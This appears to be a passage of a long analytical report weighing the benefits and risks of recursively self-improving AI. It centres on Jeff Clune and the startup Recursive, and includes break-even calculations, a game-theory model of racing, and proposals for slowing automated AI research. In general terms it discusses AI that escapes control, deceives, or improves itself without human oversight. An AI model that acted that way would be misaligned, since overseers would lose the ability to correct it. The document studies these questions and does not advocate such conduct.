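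Rethinking resource allocation also requires someone with the power to carry out the new plan. A government can tax an AI company and distribute the money only if the company is still too weak to refuse. Clune did not say how to ensure this, or who could overrule Recursive if it were the company that succeeded.

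## What benefits are claimed, and were they weighed against the risks?

Clune accepted the dangers of self-improving AI because he expected its benefits to be greater. The benefits he and other advocates promised changed a lot between 2019 and 2026.

### From curiosity to cures

In 2019, the main benefit Clune claimed for AI-generating algorithms was what researchers could learn from them about intelligence: which conditions it needs to arise, how likely it is to arise under those conditions, and how often general intelligence follows narrower kinds. The biologist John Maynard Smith had pointed out that scientists have only one evolving system to study, life on Earth, and must turn to artificial ones to find general laws. Clune thought the same was true of intelligence.

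He also hoped that different runs would produce different kinds of minds, with their own histories and cultures. People could learn from them as travelers learn from foreign civilizations, and a variety of minds might make more discoveries than a single one. He thought the manual path would produce less variety because human imagination would limit it. But he expected an AI-GA's minds to be less likely to share human values, so creating many of them would raise the chance that one is dangerous. It could also increase the amount of suffering if the minds are able to suffer.

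The research would produce other benefits along the way, such as new virtual worlds and puzzles, and algorithms that design neural networks automatically. Clune argued that these would make the research valuable even if an AI-GA proved impossible. They are a good reason to do the early research, but not to take the last step to general AI, because they don't depend on that step.

By 2024 advocates had shifted their emphasis to faster discovery. Lu and colleagues hoped that cheap automated research would let more people do science, and Hughes and colleagues wanted AI that could go beyond what people already know.

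In his 2026 essay, Clune wrote about parents losing children to leukemia and people watching their own parents decline with Alzheimer's disease. He thought superintelligence could make it possible to cure all diseases and should create abundance without further damaging the environment. He was more definite about education, writing that superintelligence "will deliver" it to everyone, personalized and almost free.

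Others at his company, Recursive, and its investors have similar hopes. GV mentions new therapies, batteries and fusion power, which would follow once Recursive has trained a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs". NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* reports that Richard Socher expects computing power to become humanity's main tool for solving its worst problems, so people will have to choose which disease to cure first. This assumes that a lack of computing power is the main obstacle to a cure, but doctors also have to test new drugs on patients, which often takes years.

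According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Tim Rocktäschel raises a different problem, the "information barrier", an idea he borrows from the novelist Stanisław Lem. It is the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. An AI that made discoveries faster would add to this problem unless it also helped people understand and use them.

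The benefits hoped for in 2026 depend on AI that can improve itself far beyond human ability. Salvaggio (2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In 1965 Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio considers the idea speculative. Most of the newer benefits, unlike the by-products Clune described in 2019, would arrive only if the explosion happened and people survived it with their interests intact.

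### How Clune weighed them

In 2019, Clune explained that he was promoting a dangerous line of research partly because he believed technology does more good than harm, but he added that this technology "could prove an exception to the rule." In his conclusion, he called for more funding if the benefits of getting general AI faster outweigh the risks, and said he believed they do.

Clune did not explain why he had decided that AI-generating algorithms were not an exception to the good record of earlier technologies. That record is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to examine it if a technology had wiped out humanity. People have also been able to recover from most of the harm technology has done, but they could not recover from the worst outcomes Clune was worried about.

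In 2026 he again concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks and called the technology "likely to be massively net beneficial." He described particular benefits in detail but mostly referred to the dangers in general terms, as "tremendous risks", and cited his earlier papers. He did not estimate the probability of catastrophe in either text.

The word "likely" also leaves the question open, because a bet can be likely to pay off and still lose money on average. A bet that wins $1 nine times out of ten and loses $1,000 the other time loses about $99 per play on average. Clune may have meant that the benefits outweigh the risks even after allowing for an unlikely disaster, but to judge that, he needed some idea of how unlikely the disaster was.

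Others weigh the same considerations very differently. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Aguirre and Clune both expect self-improving AI to be extremely powerful. Rough probabilities from both would help show whether they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, the size of the benefits, or something else.

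### Two uses of a small probability

In 2019, Clune used a 1 percent risk in his asteroid comparison, and he thought a 1 to 5 percent chance that AI-GAs would produce general AI first justified giving them a corresponding share of resources. He did not use either probability to compare benefits with risks.

Both arguments sensibly assume that an unlikely event can matter a great deal if its effects are large enough. But Clune asked for funding based on the chance of coming first, and for discussion of the chance of catastrophe. If a 1 percent chance of coming first justifies about 1 percent of the money, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe should justify spending at least as much on prevention. Clune called for safety research but did not say how much to spend on it.

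The chance that AI-GAs will produce general AI first doesn't show whether the research is a good idea. If that chance is 3 percent, society has a 3 percent chance of getting both the benefits and the special dangers of producing general AI this way. A higher chance is a reason to spend more if the benefits are greater than the dangers, and a reason to worry more if the dangers are greater. Clune made his argument for funding depend on this comparison, but he gave only his conclusion.

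### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows what the comparison would involve. This is an illustration with invented numbers, and Clune did not make it himself.

Suppose a slower path and a faster path both lead to general AI. The faster path brings a benefit *b* per year and arrives *d* years earlier, but it adds a probability *r* of losing everything at stake, *S*. Taking the faster path pays only if:

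*b* × *d* > *r* × *S*

Let *b* be 1, *d* be 5 and *S* be 1,000, so that a catastrophe would do as much harm as a thousand years of the benefits would do good. The faster path gains 5, and its expected loss is 1,000 times the added risk. The gain exceeds the expected loss only if the added risk is below 0.5 percent. If the added risk were 1 percent, the same as Clune's asteroid risk, the expected loss would be 10, twice the gain.

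The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With *b* still at 1, the added risk would have to stay below these levels:

| Years gained | Stake of 100 | Stake of 1,000 | Stake of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

Clune's 2026 list of benefits describes what superintelligence could do regardless of how people build it. If a slower path would eventually lead to the same cures, the faster path's benefit is getting them sooner, and comparing a world with cures to a world without them overstates that benefit. In 2019, Clune thought either path could produce general AI.

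The risk in the example is also only the extra risk of the faster path, not the total risk from AI. Clune says AI-GAs are more dangerous than the manual path, so this figure is above zero. But someone who thinks general AI is very dangerous on any path could still think that AI-GAs add little risk.

### What delay costs

The best argument against delay is that it would also lead to deaths. If superintelligence could end much of the suffering on Earth, people who wait five years out of caution are choosing to let many others die. Clune came close to making this argument in 2026, when he wrote that there is tremendous suffering on Earth every day.

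This can change the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths. Getting it five years earlier would save 150 million people. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the faster path would save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as it raised the risk of catastrophe by less than about 1.9 percentage points. An added risk of 1 percentage point would then be worth taking.

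But this calculation counts only people already alive. If the catastrophe also prevented 80 billion people from being born, and those lives counted equally, the limit would fall to about 0.17 percent. Clune hopes superintelligence will let people explore the stars, which suggests he cares about the distant future too.

Superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes. In the original example, suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing the same loss, and superintelligence would remove them all. Getting it five years earlier would then avoid about 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the acceptable added risk would double to about 1 percent. This higher limit applies only if the AI does remove those dangers.

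Anyone who says the benefits outweigh the risks is already claiming that the added risk is low enough, and the calculation shows how low it must be for that claim to be true. Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, so a defender of Clune could also object that the calculation gives a false impression of precision. But if the risk is unknowable, nobody can be confident that it is below the limit. Clune wrote in 2019 that it would be "the height of hubris" to be certain what general AI would be like.

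Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, because people can learn more about the risk. In the original example, a year's delay loses 1 unit of value, so it is worthwhile if safety research during that year reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. This does not justify waiting forever, since each further year loses as much value as the last and people may learn less from it. The calculation holds only if a delay by one group delays everyone. Clune would dispute that, because he believes somebody will build self-improving AI anyway.

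### What had these systems delivered by late 2026?

The benefits are easier to check than the risks, because systems based on open-ended or evolutionary search have produced measurable results. In June 2026, Socher's company reported the first results from its automated AI research system. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The company tested it on three benchmarks:

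| Task | Previous best | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes (error in bits per byte of text, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 programs for graphics chips (1 is the estimated limit of the hardware) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The gains seem real but modest. Training time on the second task fell by less than 3 percent. The improvement on the first task is more impressive when measured as a speedup, because the new method needed about 1.3 times less training time than the previous best to reach an older benchmark result. The system also did well on that task when it started from a much weaker program, although the company acknowledged that its language models might already have learned techniques that others had published.

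The company made these measurements itself, but it published materials from the runs so that others could check them. It also removed some minor cheats from the previous best solution to the first task before the comparison. It chose benchmarks that suit automated research particularly well because they have clear scores and quick feedback, which the search for an Alzheimer's treatment lacks.

In July, Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement to supply the company with computing power. It said the system had beaten "a two-year human leaderboard record", which makes a gain of 2.2 seconds sound much larger than it was. The leaderboard also wasn't purely human. METR (2026) had already found four records on it that credited an AI agent alongside a person, though it described the agents' contributions as "relatively shallow".

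Success at training tiny models quickly may not carry over to large ones. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, each lasting up to eight days, in which 18 leading AI models worked on a version of the same challenge without human help. The company, which develops AI, was not strongly convinced that methods from such contests would work on larger models or that developers would use them to train real models.

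John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that earlier attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. The published benchmark gains fit Thickstun's description better, but Aguirre could still be right about what comes next.

The evidence from mathematics is stronger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models write and modify algorithms and automated evaluators score them. The system uses evolution, but each run optimizes a score that people set, so it is not fully open-ended.

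*AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that AlphaEvolve improved the known lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers. One of these is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either three who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound for this number from 60 to 61, and raised the other four bounds by one each. These are small steps, but they add new knowledge about problems that people had found very hard. The newspaper also credits the system with breaking a 56-year-old record in matrix multiplication and improving the scheduling of Google's data centers.

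AlphaEvolve has also helped researchers outside Google, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, improve scientific software on the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, estimates in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that work that could have taken months or even years took something like days. The estimate does not come from a controlled comparison. The researchers had to define the goal carefully, and experts still have to test and review the code before anyone uses it in scientific work.

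Faster software could eventually help medical research, but neither Clune's essay nor GV's announcement names a disease that an open-ended system has helped cure. The results above also don't answer Clune's scientific questions from 2019. Systems that start with a language model build on human writing, so they reveal little about how intelligence could arise from simple beginnings and are less likely to produce the alien minds he hoped to meet.

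Clune also claims a safety benefit, writing that open-ended methods such as Rainbow Teaming can find an AI model's weaknesses and help people fix them automatically. NDTV describes this kind of testing as far more rigorous than any human team could manage alone, but gives no measurements. If the claim is right, these methods could reduce the risks. But researchers can already use them on existing models, so getting this benefit doesn't require building a self-improving superintelligence.

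## Does the claim that it will be built anyway justify building it?

Clune believes that the benefits of self-improving AI outweigh its risks, but he also gave a separate reason for working on it. He argued that if somebody will build it anyway, his refusal to take part won't prevent the danger, and careful people who work on it may be able to reduce it.

In 2019 he used this argument to explain why he published an essay about research he considered dangerous. He found it hard to imagine society not trying the fastest path to general AI, and struggled to think of a powerful technology that people had not invented soon after they could. He wrote that if AI-GAs were inevitable, people should know the risks and start organizing to reduce them. He added that some very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to make the idea public, and that he had discussed it with them at length.

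In his 2026 essay, Clune no longer qualified the claim with an "if". He wrote that he believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, and that the best thing he can do is work hard to make it safe and beneficial. He had previously used the argument to defend publishing an essay and was now using it to defend co-founding a company, but he gave no new evidence that self-improving AI is inevitable.

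### Publishing, making it safer, and building it

The argument supports publishing if other people would soon have had the same idea, because a warning gives society time to prepare. But Clune's 2019 essay also tried to recruit researchers. It said that tens of thousands of people were on the manual path and very few were working on AI-GAs, so newcomers would find the work more exciting and face less risk of someone else publishing first. Clune hoped that these newcomers and more funding would speed up AI-GAs. If they would, the arrival date depends partly on what people like him do.

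The argument that the technology will be built anyway is strongest as a reason to work on safety. Even a 10 percent chance that someone will build a very dangerous technology is enough reason to study how to make it safer.

Building the technology in a company requires several more premises:

- The company does not bring the arrival date much closer or push its rivals to hurry.
- Its AI would be safer than the AI others would build.
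- Its care affects the AI that matters most, either because the company gets there first or because rivals copy its safeguards.
- Its founders could not do more for safety in another job, such as testing other companies' models.

Even if self-improving AI is certain to arrive, its date and safety are not certain, and Clune's essay doesn't establish either. Its eventual arrival wouldn't justify building it sooner, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't excuse a doctor who hastens a patient's death.

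A defender of Clune could say that one more company does little to speed up this technology, because so many people are already trying to build it, but can make it much safer, because few of them are careful. That would be a good answer if the company mainly contributed safety, but what Recursive has shown the public so far mostly speeds up development. *Introducing Flint* presents a coding model that runs on a laptop and that a small team of people and AI agents built from scratch in under four months. The company calls it a practical test of its automated research system, the Eureka Machine. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido* (2026) reports that this system chose the model's size by testing different designs, and that anyone may download and use the model.

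Flint is a small model and probably adds little danger by itself. But it draws attention to automated AI research, and its success gives competitors a reason to invest in such research.

### When does a careful company help?

Here is an example with invented numbers. If a careful company does not try to build self-improving AI, another company will certainly build it, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the careful company tries, it has a 20 percent chance of building it first, and its AI would have a 5 percent risk.

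| What happens | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays out | – | 10% | 10% |
| It joins and nobody hurries | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| It joins and rivals hurry | 5% | 12% | 10.6% |
| It joins and everyone hurries | 8% | 12% | 11.2% |
| It joins and rivals copy its safeguards | 5% | 8% | 7.4% |

If nobody hurries, joining reduces the overall risk by only one percentage point, because the careful company usually loses the race. If its presence raises the rivals' risk by more than 1.25 points, joining increases the overall risk, even if the company is the safest one in the race.

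Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for something like the last row. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

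He also admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but we can't tell from it how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers that a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models several ways of organizing AI research, also finds that strategic competition can speed up development.

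### Have people ever held a powerful technology back?

Human reproductive cloning is probably the best counterexample to Clune's claim about history. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and scientists in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban cloning people, and most scientists think it would be wrong.

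Clune could reply that few people wanted human clones. Cloning is also unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts), and it offers a government no military advantage. Better AI can make money at every step, so there is much more pressure to continue developing it.

Biological weapons are a harder test because they do offer a military advantage. A 1972 treaty banned them but had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program. This supports Clune's pessimism, although it is easier to hide a weapons program in ordinary-looking laboratories than to hide an enormous data center. AI development would become easier to hide if researchers found ways to build powerful AI with much less computing power.

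Genetic engineering offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, the next year and agreed on safeguards, and most of the work then went ahead. The technology did arrive, but people chose to delay it and set conditions. The delay was short, though, and the biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

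Clune's claim is also hard to test fairly, because people remember inventions and overlook things that nobody built. People can sometimes delay a technology or limit how others use it, as they have in the past, even if they can't suppress it forever. Delay matters because a technology certain to arrive by 2100 could come in 2030 or in 2090, and the later date would leave 60 more years for safety research.

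The timing of any runaway improvement is still uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), models the feedback loops through which better AI speeds up AI research. In their rough calculation, these loops are not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. If that is right, the pace of progress still depends heavily on the people and money that companies put in.

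### Conitzer's game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tested whether this comparison is correct.

In his model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1 and gets nothing from the other's project. Each project also causes an expected damage of *r* to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, then:

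- if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*;
- if only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*;
- if neither starts, each gets 0.

Conitzer then considered the opposite extreme, in which a second project adds no danger. This would be true if such projects either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. If both players start, each then gets 1 − *r*. The table shows one player's payoff in his four examples.

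| | *r* = 0.25, damage adds up | *r* = 0.75, damage adds up | *r* = 1.5, damage adds up | *r* = 1.5, damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this player starts | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival starts | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, both players should start, and both are better off for it. The second column is a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, starting is a mistake even if the rival has already started, because it hurts the player who starts more than it helps them.

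When damage adds up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r* whether or not the rival starts. The rival's choice therefore doesn't affect the player's best decision, and "they will do it anyway" is no reason to start.

In the last column, the claim that it will be built anyway becomes a reason to build it. If the rival starts, joining in reduces a player's loss from 1.5 to 0.5, because the danger is already there and joining at least brings the benefit. If the rival holds back, the player does better to hold back too. Both starting and both holding back are therefore stable, but both players prefer that both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Conitzer thinks it is closer to the argument people sometimes give for going ahead.

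Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbors who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn down the whole building. Someone living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbor always does, the house is already in danger, so a second candle makes no difference. He thinks the neighbors could end up in this absurd situation if they had always lit tiny, harmless candles and kept up the habit when only large ones were available. AI companies may similarly be used to everyone pushing ahead.

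Believing that a technology will be built anyway can also help cause it to be built. In the last column, a player who starts loses 0.5 whatever the rival does. A player who holds back loses 1.5 if the rival starts and nothing otherwise. If the player thinks the rival has a probability *q* of starting, the average loss from holding back is 1.5*q*, so starting is better whenever *q* is above one-third. Two companies that wanted to avoid the technology might each build it because each thought the other had a 50 percent chance of doing so.

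Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two extremes. When *r* is 1.5, starting a second project after a rival has begun is worthwhile only if it adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

The model works best against a selfish version of the argument, in which a company joins to get its share of the benefits. Clune's version is more generous, because he hopes careful people will make the technology safer. In the model, both projects carry the same risk and neither can make the other safer. But Clune still has to show that his company will reduce the risk by more than it adds. Conitzer himself warns that nobody understands the risks well enough to assert that recursive self-improvement is safe.

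### Builders who want to choose the speed

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

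These employees evidently thought it could become possible to choose the speed of development. They did not claim that the tools for doing so already existed, and their view doesn't mean they thought anyone could prevent the technology altogether.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the same reasoning, a company that builds dangerous AI a year sooner could do a lot of harm, even if someone else would have built it the year after.

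He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreements with countries such as China. In his November essay, he added principles for legislation, including a limit on how soon companies can use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days.

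Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology business, reports that Anthropic, with no law requiring it, adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is better evidence that companies can choose to slow down than an essay would be, because delay is costly. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone, which suggests that a company is willing to do much less alone.

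Governments can also cause delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials assessed its abilities. But these measures affected the use of finished models, and a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Others want much stricter limits than he does. The AI Safety Newsletter describes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, with more than 50,000 signatures, supporting a moratorium on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law to ban superintelligence.

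### Cheating, checking and China

The most obvious objection to any agreement is that somebody will break it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

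An agreement also needs a clear rule. Companies define recursive self-improvement differently, as the Los Angeles Times notes. Some count any use of AI to help improve a model, while others count only a fully autonomous process. A rule based on the first definition would restrict ordinary work companies have done for years. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, objects to such broad limits. It does support laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. That rule is narrower, but inspectors would have to judge whether the oversight was real.

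Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Mowshowitz thinks this is an excellent idea but reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that even well-informed evaluators may be unable to share their evidence with the public.

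Foreign competition is harder to deal with, because evaluators in American companies can't see what is happening in China. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect models from theft. This could preserve an American lead long enough to use some of it for safety, but it could also make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins."

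The two governments have since taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline won't slow anyone down, but it gives both governments some practice in sharing information, which a stronger agreement would require.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei overstates the Chinese threat, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. An answer from Clune would be useful too. If he would stop under those conditions, he has a strong reason to help bring them about, and building the technology in the meantime may make that harder. If he would continue anyway, he is relying more on his judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks than on the claim that the technology is inevitable.

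## How have the researchers' public positions changed since 2019?

In 2019, Jeff Clune wrote that raising some of the dangers of AI-generating algorithms was risky for his career. Seven years later he co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, and told people who were worried about it, "I am one of you." Most of what he says about the risks has stayed the same. The bigger changes were in his job, in how many people wanted to hear about the risks, and in which ones he chose to mention.

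### Clune before Recursive

Clune was interested in the subject well before 2019. According to his CV, he served from 2013 to 2016 on an advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. The CV also lists early tenure in 2017, so when he wrote about risking his career he was probably thinking of his reputation or his next job. There is little sign that the essay hurt either. OpenAI hired him in early 2020, and he told Heaven that the company "liked the vision" and wanted him to pursue it there.

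The new job limited what Clune could say. When Heaven first interviewed him, a few weeks after the move, he talked about his past work but would reveal almost nothing about what his new team was doing. If he said less about particular dangers in those years, that is only weak evidence that he worried about them less.

By 2021 Clune was telling Heaven that "we need to take the shackles off and get out of our own way." By "shackles" he meant human designs, not safety rules, so the remark is less reckless than it sounds next to the 2019 essay. He also stressed that researchers should think about ethics from the start, and complained that most people in machine learning never really discuss where their work is heading. The article raised fairly mild questions about control, such as whether AI-designed systems would be harder to check for bias. It left out the brutal simulated worlds and suffering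 agents discussed in 2019, but that may have been Heaven's choice rather than Clune's. In December 2022 Clune discussed the safety problems of AI-generating algorithms, and how to combat them, in the TWIML AI podcast episode *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022).

In 2023, according to his CV, Clune spoke privately with Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, about regulating AI. He also commented on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and Canada's plans for safety regulation, and wrote a magazine article warning about AI-enabled scams. In 2024 Canada invited him to join an advisory group on AI risks. He chaired the AI trust and safety committee of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research center, from 2024 to 2025.

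This record shows whom he advised but not what he recommended, so he could have asked Schumer for strict rules or very light ones. He was also a senior adviser to Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, so for much of this period he advised both governments and a company they might regulate. That is common in AI, where many of the people who understand the technology work for its developers.

In 2025 Clune became a scientific adviser to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. His CV lists that role as ending in 2026, the year he co-founded Recursive. He kept his professorship at the University of British Columbia.

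### What he stopped saying, and what he added

The main claims of the 2019 essay and the 2026 one are very similar. In both, Clune says that the risks are serious, that open-ended algorithms have risks of their own, and that he expects the benefits to be greater. He reached the last conclusion long before Recursive existed, so the company can't be why he first believed it.

However, the later essay is worded more confidently. It omits two qualifications from 2019: the warning that this technology might do more harm than good, and the "if" in his argument about inevitability.

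Clune also dropped most of the specific dangers. He still writes that open-ended algorithms can surprise people, but he no longer mentions an experiment that gets out of control overnight, competition that leads to deception and violence, or an AI that nobody understands in time. He doesn't mention that simulated agents might suffer either, which would be an awkward subject for a company that plans to run open-ended experiments on a huge scale.

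The 2026 essay is short and written for general readers, and it cites the earlier papers, so these omissions may be only a change of emphasis. But a worried reader is more likely to read the essay than the earlier papers.

Clune now also argues that open-ended algorithms and recursive self-improvement can make AI development safer. He had little basis for this argument in 2019, because the methods he cites, such as Rainbow Teaming, came later. It looks like a real addition to his views, and new research could explain why he added it.

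### The founding of Recursive

Recursive Superintelligence began around the end of 2025. On April 20, Pratty (2026) reported in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* that the company was four months old and had about 20 people. Clune's CV lists him as a co-founder from January 2026.

The company launched publicly on May 13, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, and the investment firm Greycroft led the funding, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. In April, The Decoder had cited a report of a $4 billion valuation before the new money. Adding $650 million gives the later figure, so investors don't seem to have raised their estimate of the company's value, although they put in more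 money than the first reports said.

GV names eight founders. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist of Salesforce, is chief executive. The others are Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian, Tim Shi and Clune. GV also says that four of the company's employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune. Much of the research group that had described the dangers of self-modifying code therefore now worked at a company that wanted to develop it much further.

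In 2019, Clune said that AI-generating algorithms might be the fastest path to general AI, but he called this highly uncertain. Recursive later said in its launch announcement, which The Decoder quotes, that "the fastest path to superintelligence" would be AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms. Recursive named a more ambitious goal and left out the uncertainty.

The company planned to start with AI that improves its own code, the auxiliary software around it, and the systems used to train and run it. SiliconANGLE reports that Socher eventually hoped to move on to physics, chemistry and early-stage biology. According to NDTV, he thinks recursive self-improvement requires the whole process of having ideas, carrying them out and checking the results to run automatically, so one AI improving another is not enough. Meeting this standard would mean removing the human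 supervision that Zhang and colleagues described in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, at least within the research loop.

Socher also said that consumer products would arrive within quarters. That matters for safety because a company with customers has deadlines and can't wait as easily as a research group can.

At launch, Recursive had more than 25 employees and had not published any technical results. The benchmark results came in June, and on July 28 Recursive announced its multiyear computing agreement with Amazon's cloud business. The agreement is worth $410 million, more than 60 percent of the money Recursive had announced raising. Socher said in Amazon's announcement that Recursive's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. The two companies also planned to develop infrastructure specifically for large-scale automated AI research.

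### Two authors of the 2024 paper

Rocktäschel's public position seems to have changed more than Clune's, and in less time. In a 2024 Google DeepMind paper led by Edward Hughes, he and his seven co-authors wrote that they did not believe anyone should try to build a powerful open-ended system while the safety problems they listed remained unsolved. By early 2026 he had co-founded a company to build such a system.

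This isn't necessarily a contradiction. The same paper recommended developing safety and open-endedness together, and Rocktäschel may think Recursive is doing that and will solve the problems before its system becomes powerful. He may also think some of the problems are closer to being solved than they were. But neither the company, in its announcement, nor its investors say which of the problems it has solved.

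Rocktäschel's emphasis has changed too. The 2024 paper put human observers first, but in 2026 he started from the "information barrier", the limit on how much new knowledge people can absorb. The Decoder reports that Recursive wants to overcome it by fully automating the scientific method. An automated scientist could help people keep up if it explained its discoveries well, but if it only made more of them, people would fall further behind, as the 2024 paper warned.

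Hughes also left Google DeepMind for a smaller company. By July 2026 he was chief scientist of Inherent, and he signed a public statement asking for ways to slow down automated AI research. The statement is consistent with his 2024 paper, which asked institutions to prepare for new inventions, but it goes further by asking a government to help control the speed of the research.

### Stanley, Lehman and Soros

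The other three researchers' positions are harder to follow because their main statements about risk are in co-written papers. In 2017, Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros were hopeful that a gentle artificial world could produce an AI with good values. Lehman, Ecoffet and Clune were more cautious in their 2020 research agenda. But they also praised humans for outgrowing what evolution selected for, so some of the earlier optimism survived.

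Stanley and Lehman both co-wrote the 2023 OMNI paper, whose first sentence makes safety a condition of the benefits it promises. In 2017, risk had taken up only a few sentences near the end of a long argument for open-endedness. The earlier placement in 2023 is weak evidence of any one person's views, because it amounts to half a sentence in a paper by four people, and co-authors often accept wording they would not have chosen themselves.

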